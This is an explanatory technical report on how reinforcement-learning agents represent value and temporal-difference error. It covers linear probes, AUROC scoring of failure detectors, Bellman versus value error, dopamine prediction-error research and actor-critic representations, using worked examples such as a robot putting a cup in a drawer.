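# Value, reward-prediction error and progress in artificial agents: how they are represented, read out and used to detect failure

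## Background: value, return and probes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, occasionally receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Many such agents also learn to predict how much reward is still to come. This prediction is an estimate of *value*. Errors in the prediction drive much of the learning, and the standard form of this error is called temporal-difference (TD) error.

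A value estimate is a running forecast of how an attempt will end. If a robot arm or a language-model agent carries such a forecast inside it, an engineer might read it and stop a failing attempt before it does damage. This works only if the agent computes value, or progress toward its goal, somewhere inside itself, someone outside can read that quantity, and the reading signals failure early enough for the engineer to act. An agent may meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a network could compute value in a form that nobody has found a way to read, or a clear readout could fall only after a robot has dropped the cup it was carrying.

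### States, rewards and returns

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup in a drawer. At each time step t, the world is in some *state* s, which includes where the cup is, the angles of the joints and how far the drawer is open. The agent picks an *action* a, such as a small movement of the gripper. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward* r, a single number. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its actions. In this report the policy is nearly always a neural network, and it usually gives each possible action a probability, π(a|s). One attempt from start to outcome is a *run*, also called an "episode", "trajectory" or "rollout" in the literature.

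The agent seldom sees the whole state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of the field, distinguishes the state from the *observation*, a partial description that may omit information, and warns that the usual notation writes s where o would be correct. The distinction matters for claims that a policy "knows" how it is doing, because a camera can show a closed gripper without showing that the cup has begun to slip.

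The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, and all rewards count equally when γ = 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. OpenAI notes that people often train an agent to maximise the undiscounted return but use a discount in its value estimates. An agent's value estimate and the return it is scored on can therefore be slightly different quantities.

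### Value, action value and advantage

The value of a state is the return to expect from it, on average, if the agent keeps following its policy:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

A state's value is defined for a particular policy. For example, a chess position that a grandmaster wins nine times in ten may be close to hopeless for a beginner. The direct way to measure the value of a state s is to start the agent there many times, let it play to the end, and average the returns.

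The simplest reward for a task like the cup and the drawer is 1 at the end of the run for success and 0 for everything else. Set γ = 1. Every term in the return is now zero except possibly the last, so the return is 1 on a successful run and 0 on a failed one, whatever the step. The expectation becomes

$$V(s) = 1 \cdot P(\text{success} \mid s) + 0 \cdot P(\text{failure} \mid s) = P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

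and value is simply the probability of success. For a case with exact numbers, put a counter in the middle of a row of five squares and move it left or right at random, one square at a time. Leaving the row on the right is success, leaving it on the left is failure. From left to right the squares have values 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. Only the position matters. A counter that is back in the middle after forty moves has a value of 1/2, exactly as it had at the start, and the forty moves have bought it nothing.

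The return from a single run can differ from a state's value, which is the average return from that state. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes a game in which the player loses 90% of the time after reaching a state called BAD, but wins in one example run that passes through it. If a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, the value of BAD is still 0.1. An alarm at BAD would have been a false alarm for this run, but it would have been justified because the player usually loses from there.

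Once γ drops below 1, value can no longer be read as the probability of success. With γ = 0.99, a certain success fifty steps away has a value of 0.99⁴⁹, about 0.61, and so does a 61% chance of success on the next step. A discounted value depends on both how likely success is and how soon it will come. As OpenAI points out, an undiscounted value under a fixed time limit needs the time as an input, because an arm hovering over the cup is likely to succeed with 300 steps left but not with three. Elapsed time therefore sometimes affects value, but at other times it is a *nuisance variable*, one that is merely correlated with success and that a readout can pick up by mistake.

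Progress, roughly how far the task has advanced, is a separate quantity with no agreed formula, so every study has to state its own. Progress can be high while value is low, as when a robot has carried a cup nine tenths of the way but its grip is slipping.

Two more quantities concern actions. The *action value* is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and the *advantage* is how much better that is than what the policy does on average:

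$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the arm reaches for the drawer handle with probability 0.8, which leads to success 90% of the time, and otherwise pushes at the front of the drawer, which works 40% of the time. Then V = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Reaching for the handle has an advantage of +0.10, and pushing has an advantage of −0.40. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. A positive advantage doesn't show that the run is going well, because some action usually beats the average even in a nearly hopeless state.

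### Actors and critics

In an *actor-critic* agent, the *actor* chooses actions and the *critic* estimates value. They are often two outputs of one shared network. During training, the training code makes actions more probable when they turn out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable when they turn out worse. After training, the actor can choose actions by itself, so developers can discard the critic. Other agents have no separate actor. They estimate Q for every available action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate.

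Many policies in use never had a critic. Imitation learning trains a robot policy to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations, without using a reward. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements, are commonly trained this way. Most language models also come without a critic. Their basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and even when a developer later applies reinforcement learning with a critic, users get only the actor.

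Such a policy has no value output, so if it represents value, it does so somewhere in its internal activity. In one encouraging case, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*) found signals resembling TD errors inside Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, even though it was trained only to predict the next token.

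### Activations and linear probes

A neural network computes in *layers*. Each layer transforms a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes the result on. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each block of layers adds its result to a list of numbers that the network keeps for every token, called the *residual stream*. In Llama 3 70B, Demircan and colleagues had 80 blocks to search, and the residual stream after each block held 8,192 numbers per token.

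Nobody can read a value off such a list by eye, so researchers fit a *probe*, a small model that predicts some quantity from the activations of a frozen network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the tool for image classifiers and compared it to a set of thermometers, which take readings in many places at once and leave the model as it was. To build a value probe, a researcher lets the policy carry out a few hundred runs, saves the activations h from one layer at each step, and labels each of these lists with how its run ended. A *linear probe* then has the form

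$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting changes w and b and nothing else. The test comes on runs that played no part in the fitting.

A linear probe measures whether a layer holds information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Information theory implies that a layer cannot hold more information about the input than the layer before it. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, because the network had rearranged the information into a more usable form. A large, flexible probe might instead compute the odds of success itself from something close to raw pixels, so its accuracy would not show that the network had computed them. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021)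 quotes earlier researchers' concern that a complex probe may infer features that the network does not use.

Keeping the probe linear helps, but probe results still need controls, because a probe can pick up information that was there before the network learned anything. Alain and Bengio also probed a small handwritten-digit network before training it, and its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

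### Decodable and used

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it to decide what to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy case in which a variable can be decoded perfectly from a network but has no effect on its choice. A hidden label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network gives its two possible answers the scores 0 and Z − 2, and picks the answer with the higher score. The second score is always negative, so the network always picks the first answer, whatever Z is. Yet adding 2 to the second score gives Z exactly. If Z indicated whether a run was about to fail, the policy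 would contain a perfect warning that didn't change its actions.

Real models come close to this. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a language model's activations when the model had made up a false one.

A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that scores well but may be detecting which word is present, because words and categories are correlated. Similarly, a probe for value could be detecting elapsed time or which task the robot is doing.

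To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This is called an *intervention*. Demircan and colleagues intervened on a single internal feature that tracked the TD error. Setting it to zero made Llama significantly worse at a small game of choices and rewards, and made its choices fit a standard learning algorithm less well. Zeroing the feature with the weakest link to the TD error did not reduce that fit.

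If a probe can decode progress from a policy, that alone is weak evidence that the policy represents its own progress. It may be enough for an alarm, however, since an engineer can act on a reliable reading whether or not the policy uses the same information.

### Scoring a failure detector

A failure detector gives each run a score, such as one minus a value probe's output, that is higher when failure looks more likely. The usual measure of a detector's performance is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random failed run above a random successful one, with ties counting half. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two successful runs score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of one failed and one successful run, the failed run scores higher in all but the pair 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Random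 guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every failed run above every successful one gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of a detector's scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC even when its predicted probabilities are far off, and someone still has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm.

Mixing tasks can badly inflate AUROC. Suppose a hard task has eight failures in ten runs and an easy task has two failures in ten. A detector that outputs 1 for the hard task and 0 for the easy one gets an AUROC of 0.80, even though it ignores everything that happens during the run. Its *within-task AUROC*, which compares failed and successful runs only within the same task and model, is 0.5, which is chance level.

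A failure detector's AUROC is evidence of early warning only if the detector saw just the opening part of the run. A detector that sees the whole run can reach an AUROC near 1 by recognising a cup that has already fallen on the floor. The AUROC is also of little use to an engineer unless it is reported with the number of steps left before the failure.

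## The temporal-difference error

One way to learn values is to wait until a run ends, compute the return, and move the estimate for every state along the way a little toward it. This is the *Monte Carlo* method. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects each estimate one step later, by comparing it with the estimate that follows. The gap between the two is the TD error, written δ:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

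Here V is the agent's estimate, which may be wrong, and V^π is the true value under the policy. The first two terms form the *target*, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate from the new state. The last term is the earlier prediction. A positive δ means the situation looks better than it did a step ago, and a negative δ means it looks worse. The final state has a value of zero by definition, because no reward can be collected after the run ends.

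The error then drives an update:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The *step size* α is a small positive number, such as 0.1. The target contains an estimate, so the agent learns one estimate partly from another, which researchers call *bootstrapping*. This works because each target also includes one step of real experience.

A neural network has no table entry to overwrite. Instead the training code changes the weights w in the direction that raises V(s_t) when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative:

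$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_w V_w(s_t)$$

All this applies to a critic that predicts the average return. Some critics instead predict a distribution of returns and need a more elaborate error.

### A dropped cup

The robot that has to put a cup in a drawer gets a reward of 1 for success, with γ = 1. Its critic's value estimate starts at 0.6, rises to 0.8 when the gripper closes on the cup, and falls to 0.1 when the cup drops. The run then ends in failure.

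| Event | Estimate before | Reward plus estimate after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot grasps the cup | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Robot drops the cup | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Run ends in failure | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

With α = 0.1, the three estimates become 0.62, 0.73 and 0.09. The estimate for the first state rises even though the run failed, because the next step went well. The Monte Carlo method would have moved all three toward the final return of 0, giving 0.54, 0.72 and 0.09. TD learning puts most of the correction on the state just before the drop. If the robot keeps dropping cups after a grasp, the estimate for holding a cup falls, which lowers the estimate for the state before the grasp on later runs.

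### Why the errors add up

The three errors sum to −0.6, which is the outcome, 0, minus the first estimate, 0.6. This is true of every run. To see why, take a run of T steps, multiply the error at step k by γ^k, and add them all up while holding V fixed:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\delta_k = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k r_{k+1} + \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k+1}V(s_{k+1}) - \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k V(s_k)$$

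The first sum on the right is the return G₀. The other two contain nearly the same terms with opposite signs. For example, γV(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Everything cancels except −V(s₀) at the start and γ^T V(s_T) at the end, and the latter is zero because the run is over. So

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\delta_k = G_0 - V(s_0)$$

Nothing in the derivation requires V to be accurate. A critic that outputs random numbers satisfies the identity too.

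The errors in a run add up to the outcome minus the first estimate, so a failure produces no large negative error if the critic's estimate starts low and stays low. Suppose the cup is out of the robot's reach, and the critic's estimates are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03 before the run fails. The errors are then 0, −0.02 and −0.03. An alarm that goes off at any error below −0.3 would miss this failure, while an alarm that goes off at any value below 0.2 would catch it on the first step. An error of −0.7 is possible in such a run only if the estimate first climbs to at least 0.7.

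An alarm triggered by large negative errors can also miss a slow decline. If the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0 in sixty equal steps, each error is only −0.01. And a large negative error doesn't guarantee failure. If the robot picks up the dropped cup and puts it in the drawer on the next step, the errors are +0.2, −0.7 and +0.9. They sum to +0.4, but at the moment of the drop this run looks exactly like the failed one.

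When γ = 1 and no reward arrives before the end of a run, each TD error before the final step is the change in value from one step to the next. The sum of the errors so far is the current estimate minus the first one. The TD errors therefore add no information for a detector that already receives every value estimate, although they may make sudden drops easier to spot.

### What an error contains when the values are right

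Even a perfect critic produces TD errors. In the earlier example of a counter that moves at random along a row of five squares, the true values run from 1/6 to 5/6. With these values, every move to the right gives an error of +1/6 and every move to the left gives −1/6, including the moves that leave the row. The errors never shrink to zero because the direction of each move is unpredictable.

They do average to zero in every state. The true value of a state must equal the average, over everything that can happen next, of the reward plus the discounted value of the new state:

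$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\right]$$

This is the *Bellman equation*. For a fixed action, a perfect critic's TD error, averaged over what follows, equals the advantage of that action. Actor-critic training therefore uses δ as an estimate of the advantage. A single error is a noisy estimate because it also includes luck. For example, a good grasp on a cup can still produce a negative δ if the handle is wet.

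### The training code computes the error

Nothing so far requires δ to exist inside the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) gives pseudocode for an actor-critic algorithm in which the code calculates δ from the critic's outputs. After the agent takes an action and receives a reward and a new state, the code runs the critic on the old and new states and combines the two outputs with the reward to get δ. It changes the critic's weights, then changes the actor's weights by an amount that depends on a TD error.

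The TD error δ scales the changes to the actor's weights but is never an input to the actor. After training, the code that computed δ is gone, and often the reward is too. A deployed policy therefore need not represent a TD error anywhere.

To compute a temporal-difference error internally, a network would need some record of its earlier prediction, a new prediction and any reward that arrived in between. A policy that sees only the current camera image has no such record. A language model that reads a history of choices and rewards in its prompt has the information it needs, and Demircan and colleagues found their temporal-difference signals in Llama in this setting.

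An engineer can still compute δ for a deployed policy from outside, given a value estimate from a critic or a probe. If the result matched some activation inside the network, that would be a finding about the network, which the calculation alone does not provide.

### Two quantities with one name

Rojas and Lee point out that researchers use "TD error" for two quantities that can differ. The *explicit* TD error is the one defined above, target minus prediction. The *implicit* TD error is how far the prediction actually moves when the training code makes its update, divided by the step size:

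$$\delta^{i}_t = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(V_{\text{after}}(s_t) - V_{\text{before}}(s_t)\right)$$

Rojas and Lee trace the two readings to the 1988 paper in which Richard Sutton introduced TD learning. They describe the implicit error as a difference between "temporally successive predictions", which can mislead because their formula compares two predictions for the *same* state, before and after an update. The difference between V(s_{t+1}) and V(s_t) is instead part of the explicit error.

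If the agent stores its values in a table, the two errors are equal. The update adds αδ to one entry, and dividing the change by α gives δ back. They come apart as soon as states share weights. In a linear model, V(s) = w · x, where x is a list of numbers describing the state, called its *features*. The update adds αδx to the weights, so the new prediction for the same state is

$$(w + \alpha\delta x)\cdot x = w\cdot x + \alpha\,\delta\,\lVert x\rVert^2$$

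and therefore

$$\delta^i = \delta\,\lVert x\rVert^2$$

Suppose x = (1, 2), δ = 0.2 and α = 0.1. The squared length of x is 5, so the linear model's update changes the prediction by 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.10. Dividing this change by α gives an implicit error of 1.0. A table is the special case in which x has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Its squared length is then 1, so the same δ and α would change the prediction by 0.02.

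Updating on a *batch* of several transitions at once makes the two errors differ more, because an update for one state also changes the predictions for every state with overlapping features. For a linear model, Rojas and Lee show that the batch averages of the two errors match only if each sample's features have an average inner product of 1 with the features of the whole batch, or if learning has already converged. Deep networks have no equally simple formula, but when the step is very small, the ratio of the two errors is close to the squared length of the gradient, which varies across states and during training.

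Rojas and Lee measured the gap in two tasks, averaging over four runs in each. The first was balancing an inverted pendulum, with either a linear model that learned from one transition at a time or a network with two hidden layers that learned from batches of 32. The second was the Atari game *Breakout*, with a network of either 0.4 million or 6.7 million weights. The linear model had a gap, but the pendulum network had a larger one, and in *Breakout* the gap was larger for the bigger network. In both tasks the gap shrank as learning converged.

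Rojas and Lee take these results as evidence that the two errors differ more in more nonlinear networks. The derivations support the claim that the errors differ, but neither experiment isolates nonlinearity as the cause. The pendulum test changed the network and the batching together. The two Breakout networks differed only in width. Both learned with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, so dividing the change in a prediction by α doesn't undo the update as neatly as in the linear case. That alone could make the gap larger in a network with more weights.

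The choice between the explicit and implicit TD error matters for algorithms that reuse the error. Some agents maximise average reward per step and use the TD error to keep a running estimate of that average. In Breakout, this estimate could diverge when it was updated with the explicit error, and it was more stable with the implicit error. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, an actor-critic agent did slightly better when it used the implicit error as its estimate of the advantage.

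The implicit error exists only when the weights change. A deployed network with frozen weights has none, so anyone searching it for a prediction-error signal must be looking for an explicit one.

### Small errors do not mean accurate values

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows why small TD errors are not a reliable sign of a good critic, even though a perfect critic has an average TD error of zero in every state. The paper distinguishes the *Bellman error* of a state, which is its average TD error over everything that can happen next, from the *value error*, written Δ, which is the estimate minus the true value. A record of transitions is enough to estimate the Bellman error. The value error is what matters to someone relying on the critic, but it is usually impossible to measure directly because nobody knows the true values.

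Fujimoto and colleagues work with action values and give the error the opposite sign, but the argument is the same for V. Replace V by V^π + Δ in the definition of δ and take the average. The true values cancel, by the Bellman equation, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_t \mid s_t = s\right] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s')\right] - \Delta(s)$$

The Bellman error is the difference between the critic's value errors at two consecutive steps, so errors of similar size and the same sign mostly cancel.

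With γ = 0.99, a critic that is too high by exactly 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of magnitude 0.01. A second critic that is also off by 1 everywhere, but too high or too low at random, is equally inaccurate, yet its Bellman error has an average magnitude of about 1. If the first critic were too high by 100 everywhere, its Bellman error would have a magnitude of 1, about the same as the second critic's, although its values would be 100 times further off.

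If we average the summing identity over all the runs that start in a state, the discounted sum of future TD errors equals the true value minus the estimate. Small TD errors that keep the same sign at every step can therefore add up to a large error in the value estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues calculate that at γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of size 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

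Small TD errors during a robot's run do not show that the run is likely to succeed. For example, a critic might output 0.9 throughout a run in which success was never likely. With γ = 1 and no reward before the end, every TD error is zero until the robot fails, which produces a single error of −0.9.

Missing data creates a second problem. In an example from Fujimoto and colleagues, one state leads to a second and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second. A critic that assigns 99 to the first and 100 to the second has a Bellman error of zero on this dataset at γ = 0.99, because 0.99 × 100 = 99. The dataset has no step out of the second state, so nothing corrects the 100. Robot data that stops at successful grasps could leave the value of a dropped cup just as unconstrained.

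To test whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics to evaluate fixed policies in five simulated movement tasks. They chose deterministic tasks and policies, so that each TD error equals the Bellman error. Bellman residual minimisation minimises the squared TD error by adjusting both the earlier prediction and the one in the target. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed and adjusts only the earlier prediction. The results for Humanoid, a task with a simulated human body, show how far TD error and value error can diverge. Value error is given as a fraction of the average true value.

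| Training data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own runs | Bellman residual minimisation | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| The policy's own runs | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Runs of a very noisy version | Bellman residual minimisation | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Runs of a very noisy version | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, the critic whose Bellman error was thousands of times larger was about six times more accurate. When the first method's training data got worse, its Bellman error fell from 1.11 to 0.07, while its value error rose tenfold.

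TD errors are worth minimising during training. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics trained by the same method, on the policy's own runs, critics with smaller Bellman errors also had smaller value errors. The measure fails when the critics being compared were trained in different ways, or when the data misses some of the situations the policy will meet. It is safer to compare a critic's estimates with actual outcomes. For example, if a critic outputs 0.8 as the probability of success in a thousand different runs, about eight hundred of them should succeed.

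### Where "reward-prediction error" comes from

The TD error's other name, reward-prediction error, comes from research on animals. By the 1970s psychologists had models in which animals learn only when an outcome differs from what they expected. Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to predictions that change from moment to moment, and this became TD learning. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, then argued that neurons in the monkey midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, signal something very like δ.

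The evidence came from recordings of single dopamine neurons while monkeys learned that a light meant fruit juice. Before learning, the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After learning, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its normal rate when it was due, more than a second after the light. Schultz and colleagues reported that between 55% and 80% of the neurons showed such responses. With γ = 1 and a drop of juice worth 1, the formula gives the same pattern. The light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so δ = +1. The juice brings a reward of 1 while the prediction falls back to 0, so δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Without the juice, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

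Many laboratories have replicated the basic pattern, but researchers now dispute what it means. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals look backward from a reward to find what caused it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. They designed eleven tests for which this account and the prediction-error account predict different results. In one, mice that had never had sugar water received drops of it at random times, every twelve seconds on average. A prediction error should start high, when the drops are a complete surprise, and fall slightly as the animal comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response rose in every mouse.

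Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended the older view with a different experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards and found that this weakened the link between a cue and its reward more when the extra rewards came without a cue than when they had a cue of their own. They took this as support for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes the conclusion on the grounds that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as one, which would protect the original link under the backward-looking account too.

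Others keep the idea of a prediction error but widen it. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, expect the field to either improve the TD account substantially or abandon it. This debate doesn't affect the equations for artificial agents, which define δ without making any claim about neurons. But it makes dopamine weak evidence that any successful learner must represent a TD error internally.

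One of the proposed revisions is useful for artificial networks regardless of what dopamine does. Dudhabhate and Costa describe evidence that different dopamine neurons follow different things, such as movement and the history of rewards, and note that several groups explain this with parallel value signals. In the *vector* version of this idea, the value estimate is a weighted sum of N features, V(s) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(s), and each neuron carries the error for its own feature:

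$$\delta_i = \frac{r}{N} + \gamma\,w_i x_i(s') - w_i x_i(s), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i = \delta$$

Suppose the robot's estimate of 0.8 consists of 0.6 from a feature for its grip and 0.2 from a feature for the open drawer. The cup drops, and in the same step the drawer slides half shut. The grip's contribution falls to 0 and the drawer's to 0.1. The two partial errors are −0.6 and −0.1, which add up to −0.7, as before.

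Many deep critics already have this structure, because their last layer computes value as a weighted sum of activations. A researcher looking for a single unit that tracks δ might find only units that each carry part of it, some of which seem to respond to a grip or a drawer. A linear probe that combines many units could still recover δ.

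## How value functions are represented inside deep reinforcement learning agents

A deep agent calculates its value estimate from raw observations in a series of steps. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network small enough to follow this calculation from start to finish. The network plays *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player runs to the right past saws, lava and moving enemies and collects a coin at the end of the level. They trained it for about two billion time steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common actor-critic algorithm. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's output estimates the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for the time it will take.

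### From image to value

The input is a single 64 × 64 colour image. The network has no memory, so the game paints the player's velocity into a corner of every image. Five convolutional layers scan the image for local patterns, and two ordinary layers then condense the result into 512 activations, h. The final layer computes ten weighted sums of those same 512 numbers, one for value and one for each of nine actions:

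$$V = w_V \cdot h + b_V, \qquad \text{score}_a = w_a \cdot h + b_a$$

The softmax function turns the nine action scores into probabilities. Everything below the final layer is the *trunk*. In the final layer, the *value head* outputs the value and the *policy head* outputs the action scores.

The value head has the form of a linear probe without the squashing function, but training it also changes the trunk to make value easier to compute from h. A probe should therefore be able to recover value from a trunk trained this way.

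The policy head does not take the value estimate V as an input, so if anything like value influences the agent's actions, it does so through the activations that feed both the policy head and the value head.

In other agents, the actor and the critic have separate trunks and share no weights. The critic affects the actor only during training, by supplying advantage estimates. Finding a representation of value inside such an actor is more interesting, because the actor was not directly trained to predict value.

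Activations can appear to track progress even in an untrained network, so researchers should still check one first. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, trained agents with a shared trunk to pick up an object with a simulated robot gripper. They plotted the trunk's 64 output activations in three dimensions for three successful runs, and states with similar rewards lay close together. The reward rose as the gripper neared the object, so the plot looked rather like a map of progress. Some of these agents received compressed codes from a separately trained image model instead of raw images. For those agents, a policy network with random weights produced a similar plot, so the order was already present in the input.

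### A distribution instead of a single number

A *distributional* critic outputs a probability for each of several possible returns, where an ordinary value head outputs only the average. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, covers the best-known version, C51, among the successors to the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates action values and has no separate actor. C51 uses 51 fixed returns z₁ to z₅₁. The network outputs a score for each, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ, and the value is their weighted average:

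$$V = \sum_i z_i\,p_i$$

Suppose a robot has four cups to put away and gets a reward of 1 for each. Five possible returns are enough here.

| Situation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cups within reach, two out of reach | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All four cups on a wobbling tray | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

An ordinary critic would output 2 in both situations. The distribution also shows that the robot with the tray has an even chance of ending up with nothing.

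The learning rule needs an extra step because discounted returns seldom match the values on the fixed list. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 and enters a state where the critic gives returns of 0 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each. Discounting these returns and adding the reward changes 0 to 1 and 2 to 2.8. Since 2.8 is not on the list, the training code splits its probability between the neighbouring values, giving 0.1 to 2 and 0.4 to 3. The target is then 0.5 on 1, 0.1 on 2 and 0.4 on 3, which averages 1.9, the same as the ordinary rule gives. Training moves the old prediction toward this whole list of probabilities, so no single number serves as the TD error.

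With a single success-or-failure reward and no discount, the value is already the probability of success, so a distribution of returns adds no information. Distributions become useful when some failures are worse than others or when the timing of success matters.

In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons do something similar. On their account, neurons that respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones learn optimistic predictions, and neurons with the opposite bias learn pessimistic ones. Together, they would represent a range of possible rewards. Recordings from mice fitted this pattern.

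### What the actor needs and what the critic needs

By 2021 two research groups had reported that agents learn faster and generalise better when the actor and critic have separate trunks. They thought this was because the actor's and critic's training signals interfere in a shared trunk, and because a critic can reuse data more often than an actor before overfitting. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Garcin, McInroe and colleagues propose a further reason, that the actor and critic need different information.

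One example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It sees the parts on the line and the specification they should meet, and accepts or rejects one part at a time. Accepting a defective part ends the run. A correct decision earns a reward of 1, a mistake earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 1. If the agent always decides correctly, its value is the number of parts left.

| Parts left | Current part | Best action | Value |
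|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good | Accept | 3 |
| 3 | Defective | Reject | 3 |
| 30 | Good | Accept | 30 |
| 30 | Defective | Reject | 30 |

Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation as the smallest one that still allows perfect performance. For the critic, that is the number of parts left. An actor that received only this number couldn't tell a good part from a defective one, so it would have to follow a rule that ignores quality, such as rejecting every part so that the run never ends early.

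The actor needs to represent only one bit, accept or reject, which doesn't distinguish 3 parts left from 30. A policy can therefore act perfectly without representing its value or progress. Real networks don't have to compress this far, so the example doesn't show how much value information a trained actor keeps.

To find out, Garcin and colleagues trained three actor-critic algorithms, each with a shared trunk and with separate ones, on Procgen. This is a set of 16 video games, including a version of CoinRun, that generate new levels automatically. Each agent trained on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps. Garcin and colleagues then sampled 4,096 time steps and estimated the *mutual information* between the trunk's output Z and other quantities:

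$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing X tells you about Y. If success and failure are equally likely, it is one bit when the features always reveal which is coming and zero when they are unrelated to the outcome. For value, Garcin and colleagues used the discounted rewards that the agent went on to collect. The table gives their results for PPO as changes relative to a shared trunk.

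| Information measured | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| I(Z; L): which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z; V): the return from here on | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z, Z′); A): the action, given the features before and after it | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z; Z′): the features at the next step | −96% | +324% |

Most of this is consistent with the assembly-line example. Knowing whether the current part is defective doesn't help predict the next part, but the number of parts left almost perfectly predicts how many will be left at the next step. The critic also gains information about the level, because value depends on everything still to come in that level.

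The actor's 37% gain in value information is surprising because the separate actor had no value head. Garcin and colleagues compared the information in the actor's features with that in the images it received. The shared trunk kept about 89% of the available value information and the separate actor about 90%, not a significant difference. The gain came from a change in the data, as the critic's advantage estimates had steered the policy toward situations whose images carried more information about value.

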